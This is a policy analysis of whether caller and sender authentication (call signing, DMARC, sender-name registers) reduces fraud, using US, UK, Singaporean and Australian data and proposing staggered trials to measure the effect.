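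The FCC already forbids phone companies to block 911 calls unless they know without doubt that a call is unlawful. The technical case for this is strong because some emergency calls have to pass through older equipment during the move to newer systems and could lose their signatures on the way. Exempting calls to an emergency line is also fairly safe, since a scammer who uses the exemption reaches only that line. Exempting calls from a crisis centre is riskier because phone companies identify them by the number displayed, and scammers would have a reason to spoof a number that always gets through. The centre's calls should therefore carry an A-level signature, and phone companies should ring the centre before blocking its number.

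## Judging whether the new default reduces fraud

The burden on honest senders is justified only if default distrust prevents more harm than it causes. A regulator can't show that by counting registered names or blocked messages, because both can rise while people lose as much money as before. The case for the new default depends on five premises, and a regime can fail if any of them is false.

### Five premises and the evidence for each

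| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Figure easily mistaken for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Most legitimate senders are authenticated | The share of legitimate messages that arrive with a valid result, counted separately for small senders | The number of senders enrolled |
| 2. The check is hard to pass falsely | The share of confirmed impersonations that had a valid result, and the share of forged test applications that reviewers approve | The number of permits revoked |
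| 3. Failure has a consequence | What receivers did with a sample of failing messages, and how people responded to labels | The number of domains with a DMARC record |
| 4. Fraud does not simply move | Losses through every channel, compared with a similar group that the rule doesn't yet cover | A fall in the protected channel |
| 5. Errors cost less than the fraud prevented | False positives found by sampling, and their cost, set against the losses prevented | The number of messages blocked |

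The weak points differ by channel. American call signing is weak on the first two premises, since little more than half of calls arrive signed and some spoofed calls carry the highest attestation level, A. Email is weakest on the third, because most domains with a DMARC record use it only to monitor mail. Google's 65% fall in unauthenticated mail supports the first premise but none of the others. For texts with sender names, Singapore's register does well on the first and third premises, but where the scammers went remains an open question.

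Data from networks and registries can test the first three premises. Testing the last two requires figures on fraud and on mistakes, which are much harder to get.

### What blocking every unsigned call would do

TransNexus found that 54.8% of the calls its customers received in August 2026 were signed. Blocking every unsigned call would therefore stop 45,200 of every 100,000 calls. TransNexus gives no robocall rate for unsigned calls, but if it were 6.4%, double the 3.2% reported overall, about 2,900 of the blocked calls would be robocalls and about 42,300 (94%) would not.

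The same calculation at higher levels of signing gives:

| Share of calls signed | Calls blocked per 100,000 | Robocalls among them | Other calls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.8% | 45,200 | 2,893 | 42,307 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 640 | 9,360 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 64 | 936 |

As more calls are signed, the rule blocks far fewer ordinary calls, but they still make up 94% of all blocked calls because the assumed robocall rate stays the same. If 99% of calls were signed, the rule would also block very few robocalls.

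The robocall rate among unsigned calls should rise if honest callers get signatures faster than robocallers do. If all 2,893 unsigned robocalls stayed unsigned while honest callers raised the overall signing rate to 90%, those robocalls would make up 29% of blocked calls. At 99%, only 1,000 calls would be unsigned, so most of the original 2,893 robocalls would have to be signed too. If 500 of them, about one in six, remained unsigned, they would make up half of blocked calls, but the rule would miss most robocalls.

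TransNexus's definitions need checking before anyone relies on these numbers. It describes the 3.2% as the share of robocalls "among all calls", but the figure appears under a heading about signed robocalls. The rates for A, B and C average 2.9% when weighted by the number of calls. If the 3.2% covers only signed calls, it doesn't measure robocalls among unsigned ones. If it covers all calls, the unsigned rate is about 3.6%, and 96% of the blocked calls would not be robocalls. The unexplained gap between the total of the three attestation shares and the signed share has also widened, from 2.4 percentage points in TransNexus's September 2025 figures to 7.3, so the data or the method may have changed.

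Robocalls are also not the same as fraud. *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 4.1 Billion Robocalls in September 2025* (2025), from the call-blocking app company YouMail, classes 40% of that month's robocalls as notifications and payment reminders. If the same share applied here, nearly 1,200 of the 2,893 blocked robocalls would be messages like the clinic's appointment reminders, while some of the other 42,300 calls would be scams by live callers.

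A blanket rule against unauthenticated calls would also affect small phone companies far more than large ones. By TNS's 2025 figures, it would block 15% of calls between the largest carriers and 82.5% of calls between smaller ones.

The FCC's proposal is much narrower, because it exempts calls that arrive from non-IP networks. Many of the 45,200 unsigned calls probably lost their signatures on older equipment, so the proposal might block only a small fraction of them.

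The fifth premise looks very weak for the blanket rule, even on generous assumptions. The rule would stop nearly 15 other calls for each robocall. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) counts 44.5 billion robocalls in the first ten months of that year, or about 53 billion a year. If phone scams cost Americans $27 billion a year, as Hiya's survey implies, and robocalls caused all of it, each robocall would do about 50 cents of damage on average. Blocking would then be worthwhile only if losing an ordinary call cost less than about 3.5 cents. Based on the losses people actually reported, the limit is a fraction of a cent. Unsigned robocalls may do more harm than average, but they would have to do many times more to justify the rule at today's level of signing.

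### Complaints and call volumes

Complaints about robocalls in the United States have fallen sharply. *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*, published by In Compliance Magazine, shows that informal complaints to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fell 59%, from 333,146 in 2018 to 135,268 in 2023, then rose to 159,804 in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission, which runs the national Do Not Call list, also reports that robocall complaints fell steadily from the 2017 fiscal year to 2024, then rose slightly in 2025.

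Call signing can't have started this decline, because phone companies didn't deploy it widely until about 2021. The FTC credits its own enforcement, including cases against internet phone companies that carried illegal calls. That is plausible, but the agency has an interest in that explanation, and some people may have stopped answering unknown numbers or given up complaining. Of the 906,622 complaints the FCC received from 2020 to 2024, 23% concerned misleading caller ID. A regulator judging call signing should track those complaints, because signing doesn't stop telemarketers who show their real numbers.

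Complaint fatigue doesn't affect call volumes, but a drop in calls can be credited to the wrong cause. YouMail counted just under 3.8 billion robocalls in October 2025, nearly 24% fewer than a year earlier. The share of calls that reached TransNexus's customers with a signature also fell sharply in the year to September 2025. If that share had risen, someone would probably have credited signing with the drop in robocalls.

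Someone could also report either a large improvement or a slight deterioration from the same series, depending on which months they compared. YouMail's total for the first ten months of 2025 was almost 2% higher than for the same months of 2024, despite the big fall in October.

### Reports and losses by channel

The FTC also collects fraud reports from the public and from other organisations, and records how the scammer first made contact if the victim mentions it. The table compares the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) with the 2025 figures in Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. The row for all known methods includes mail, online advertisements and "other", which don't have their own rows.

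| First contact | Reports, 2024 | Reports, 2025 | Losses, 2024 | Losses, 2025 | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 246,784 | 411,424 | $470m | $639m | +36% |
| Email | 371,651 | 361,081 | $502m | $569m | +13% |
| Phone call | 284,659 | 290,427 | $948m | $1,108m | +17% |
| Social media | 186,826 | 197,776 | $1,858m | $2,053m | +10% |
| Website or app | 186,663 | 221,923 | $976m | $1,116m | +14% |
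| All known methods | 1,509,002 | 1,759,790 | $6,162m | $7,170m | +16% |
| Method not given | 1,091,676 | 1,265,313 | $6,375m | about $8,690m | +36% |

These are unverified reports, and the FTC revises its totals as late reports arrive. Its figure for total 2024 losses has since risen by about 2%, so the increases in the table are probably slightly too large.

The last row makes displacement very hard to measure, because more than half of the money has no known channel. That amount grew by $2.3 billion, more than twice the growth in all the known channels combined. Even a modest change in how those scams began could reverse the ranking of the known channels. Asking every victim how the scammer first made contact would be an inexpensive improvement.

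Reports of text scams rose by 67%, partly because the FTC added new sources of data. Its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) lists about 40 new sources on road-toll scams, covering 30 states, and a later issue of *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports 70 new sources of all kinds over the year. The FTC attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of government impersonation to fake messages about unpaid tolls. The new sources affect losses less, because most people who report a fake toll demand haven't paid it. Losses to text scams still rose by 36%, more than twice the average for known methods, so the problem probably got worse.

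The figures on phone calls go back to before call signing was widespread. *An Overview of the Federal Trade Commission's 2020 Consumer Reports*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), says phone calls accounted for 31% of the 2020 reports that gave a contact method, which works out to roughly 389,000 reports, and for $436 million in losses. By 2025, reports involving phone calls had fallen by about a quarter, while losses had grown to two and a half times their 2020 level, before adjusting for inflation.

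This is a success if measured by reports but a failure if measured by money lost. Signing and enforcement may have removed many crude mass calls but left the scammers who spend a long time on one victim. British figures on bank and police impersonation also show fewer cases and a higher average loss. But the American pattern would look the same if signing had made no difference and scammers had become more ambitious.

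The FTC's figures for email scams leave out much of the damage to businesses. Techlicious reports that the FBI received nearly 25,000 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3 billion, or about $120,000 each. The $3 billion is more than five times the FTC's total for all email scams. AARP (2026), the organisation for older Americans, points out that the two series overlap. They therefore shouldn't be added together. A regulator could reach opposite conclusions about DMARC depending on which series it watched. Neither series separates emails that spoofed a real domain from those that used a lookalike or a hijacked account, so both totals could rise even if DMARC were stopping nearly all exact spoofing.

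### Before and after in four countries

The best available comparisons outside the United States have similar gaps. Each row below compares the figures most closely related to the control with a broader measure.

| Country and control | Closest measure | Broader measure |
|---|---|---|
| United States, call signing | Phone fraud reports: about 389,000 in 2020, 290,000 in 2025 | Phone fraud losses: $436m in 2020, $1,108m in 2025 |
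| Singapore, register of sender names | SMS scam cases: down 65% from 2024 to 2025 | All scam cases: 13,576 in the first half of 2022, about 16,800 in the first half of 2026 |
| United Kingdom, call blocking and bank measures | Losses to bank and police impersonation: £137.3m in 2021, £55.5m in 2025 | Losses to all scams in which customers sent the money: £583.2m in 2021, £576.4m in 2025 |
| Australia, register of sender names | Losses to text scams: A$13.8m in the first nine months of 2025 | Label in force only since July 2026 |

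SMS scams in Singapore fell 64%, but total scam cases were still about 24% higher than four years earlier. The register may have prevented an even larger rise. The fall in SMS scams isn't a reliable measure of the register's effect, because the comparison starts in the quarter of the OCBC attack.

For Australia, the ACMA figure gives a baseline of about A$1.5 million a month. Comparing July to December 2026 with the same months of 2025 would account for seasonal scams, such as fake parcel messages before Christmas, but not for other anti-scam measures introduced in between.

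### Whether the fraud moved

British losses to bank and police impersonation fell by £82 million between 2021 and 2025, while losses to all other scams in the same series grew by £75 million. Investment scams, which account for part of that growth, have also been growing quickly in the United States, where British call blocking and payment warnings don't apply, so some of the British rise would probably have happened anyway. The ratio of the two amounts, over 90%, therefore probably overstates how much of the fraud moved to other scams.

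US losses to scams that begin on social media raise the same difficulty. The FTC (2026) reports that these losses have grown eightfold since 2020, far faster than losses to phone scams. More than half of the 2025 total went to investment scams, which often started with an ad or a post. Gangs that used to spoof calls from banks might have switched to these scams, but the growth could equally well have come from new scammers.

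Direct evidence of displacement would come from tracking the same scammers from one channel to another. TNS (2022) came fairly close when it found that 48% of scam texts sent in bulk in December 2021 came from a spammer who also made robocalls. TNS saw texting as a logical way to get around call signing. Many scammers clearly used both channels, but they may have done so all along. Evidence that they switched would have to show their calls falling as their texts rose, preferably just after phone companies began checking signatures.

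Looking only for a fall in one channel and a rise in another is unreliable, because different sources disagree about which channels are growing:

- The National Consumers League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) found that complaints about scams starting with a phone call fell by 42%, while those starting on the web rose by 36%. It had only 1,376 complaints, and warns that they don't represent fraud victims nationally.
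- The FTC's much larger collection shows phone reports rising by 2% in the same year.
- In a survey described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of scams that began with a phone call rose from 9% to 11%, and the share that began on social media fell from 23% to 17%.

The survey's shares add up to 100%, so growth in one channel lowers the others' shares even if no scammers have switched channels. The survey also puts SMS and messaging apps in one category, whose share rose from 20% to 30%. This makes it useless for judging a register that covers only SMS, because a scammer who moved from texts to WhatsApp would stay in the same category.

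A control can be worthwhile even if scammers switch to other channels. A scammer who can no longer appear in the bank's own message thread may send iMessages from a random address instead, but fewer people will probably believe those messages. If the number of victims falls from 100 to 70 because the new route is less convincing, the register has prevented 30 frauds, even if every scammer is still operating. An evaluation therefore needs to count total victims as well as track where the scammers went.

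### Why rising totals don't prove failure

Reported American fraud losses rose from about $12.5 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025. Investment scams made up about two-thirds of the increase, rising from $5.7 billion to $7.9 billion. Many investment scammers persuade victims to trust a stranger or a fake trading site, so they don't need to spoof anyone's number or domain.

The FTC (2026) counted $3.5 billion in losses to impostor scams, up 19% from the originally reported 2024 figure and nearly three times the 2020 total. But this category includes scammers posing as romantic partners, relatives or technical support, who may use any channel. Losses to scammers posing as government agencies, which are closer to what sender authentication is meant to prevent, rose from $789 million to about $920 million.

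The effect of a control on one channel can also be too small to see in a national total. Text scams account for 4% of all reported American fraud losses, or 9% if the losses with no known channel are split the same way as the rest. A measure that ended all text fraud, without pushing any of it to other channels, would lower the total by 4% to 9%. Total losses rose by about a quarter in 2025, which would have hidden a drop of that size.

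A few very large thefts can have the same effect. The median loss fell from $498 to $414 in 2025, according to Experian, while the average across all reports rose from about $4,800 to $5,200. The increase must have come from larger losses, so a regulator should publish the number of victims in each range of losses as well as the total.

Analysts also can't separate the effect of authentication from the growth of AI in the totals, because they have no reliable estimate of how many scams use AI. If a register prevented a third of text fraud in a year when AI made the remaining scammers twice as productive, losses would still rise by a third. Measuring the register's effect requires an estimate of what losses would have been without it, which national statistics don't provide.

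### An evaluation that would settle more

Staggering the start of a rule can supply the missing comparison. For example, if a country is about to label unregistered sender names, a large phone company could turn on the label for a random half of its customers in January and for the rest in July. Until July, the two groups would face the same scammers, economy and AI tools, and would differ only in the label.

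Banks would then count how many people in each half lost money to scams through any channel, so the researchers would see if labelled customers lost less to texts but more to WhatsApp scams. The phone company could give the banks the two customer lists and get back only totals for each, so no one would need to publish individual losses.

The groups have to be large because few people lose money to text scams in a given month. Suppose one person in 10,000 loses money this way within six months, and the label cuts this by a third. With 100,000 customers in each group, the expected result is 10 victims without the label and about 7 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With two million in each group, the expected result is 200 victims against 133, a difference that would very rarely happen by chance. Counting victims is also more reliable than adding up losses, since one person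 who lost A$500,000 could outweigh hundreds of smaller cases.

The same trial could measure false positives. The clinic's patients would fall into both groups, so the clinic could compare how many in each group missed their appointments. A phone company could block unsigned calls for half of its customers and ask a sample from each half whether an expected call had failed to arrive. Emergency numbers would stay exempt.

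A trial that assigns the label to only some customers can mismeasure its effect, because scammers may respond to the label. If it makes texting so unprofitable that they leave the country, both groups benefit and the difference between them understates the effect. If they instead learn which customers lack the label and concentrate on them, the difference overstates it. The company should therefore keep the list of labelled customers secret, and the regulator should watch whether losses among unlabelled customers rise after January.

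This problem is worse when a trial compares phone companies. Suppose two companies each have 100 fraud victims a month. One starts blocking, and 20 of the frauds move to the other. The first now has 80 victims and the second 120, so blocking appears to cut fraud by a third, although the total is still 200. A trial can detect this by varying how many companies start early in different regions. If customers of the late starters lose more where most other companies are already blocking, fraud has moved to them.

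The FCC's earlier deadlines allow a rougher comparison. Small phone companies without their own network facilities had to implement STIR/SHAKEN by June 2022, and most small companies with facilities by June 2023. Researchers could compare robocalls from the two groups in the year between. However, the FCC had moved up the first group's deadline because it considered those companies a likely source of illegal robocalls. The comparison would therefore be credible only if the two groups' robocalls had followed similar trends before June 2022.

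The FCC's May 2026 proposal is a chance to get better evidence. In it, the FCC asks how to measure any fall in illegal calls and, separately, whether small companies should start later. Giving all small companies the same extra time would repeat the earlier problem, because they differ from large ones in many ways. Assigning small companies early or late dates by lottery would create two similar groups at little extra cost. INCOMPAS and others have also suggested that phone companies and their analytics partners report how well signing performs. Those reports could provide evidence on the first two premises, but banks would still have to supply data on losses.

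Frontier Economics' evaluation of the British refund rules comes close to this approach, although it studied who pays for fraud rather than who may send a message. It counted losses on payments both inside and outside the rules, but had no unaffected firms for comparison. A regulator who did the same count and also staggered the rule's start would get a much clearer answer. The regulator would have to plan the staggered start before the rule takes effect, because once everyone has the label, no comparison group remains.
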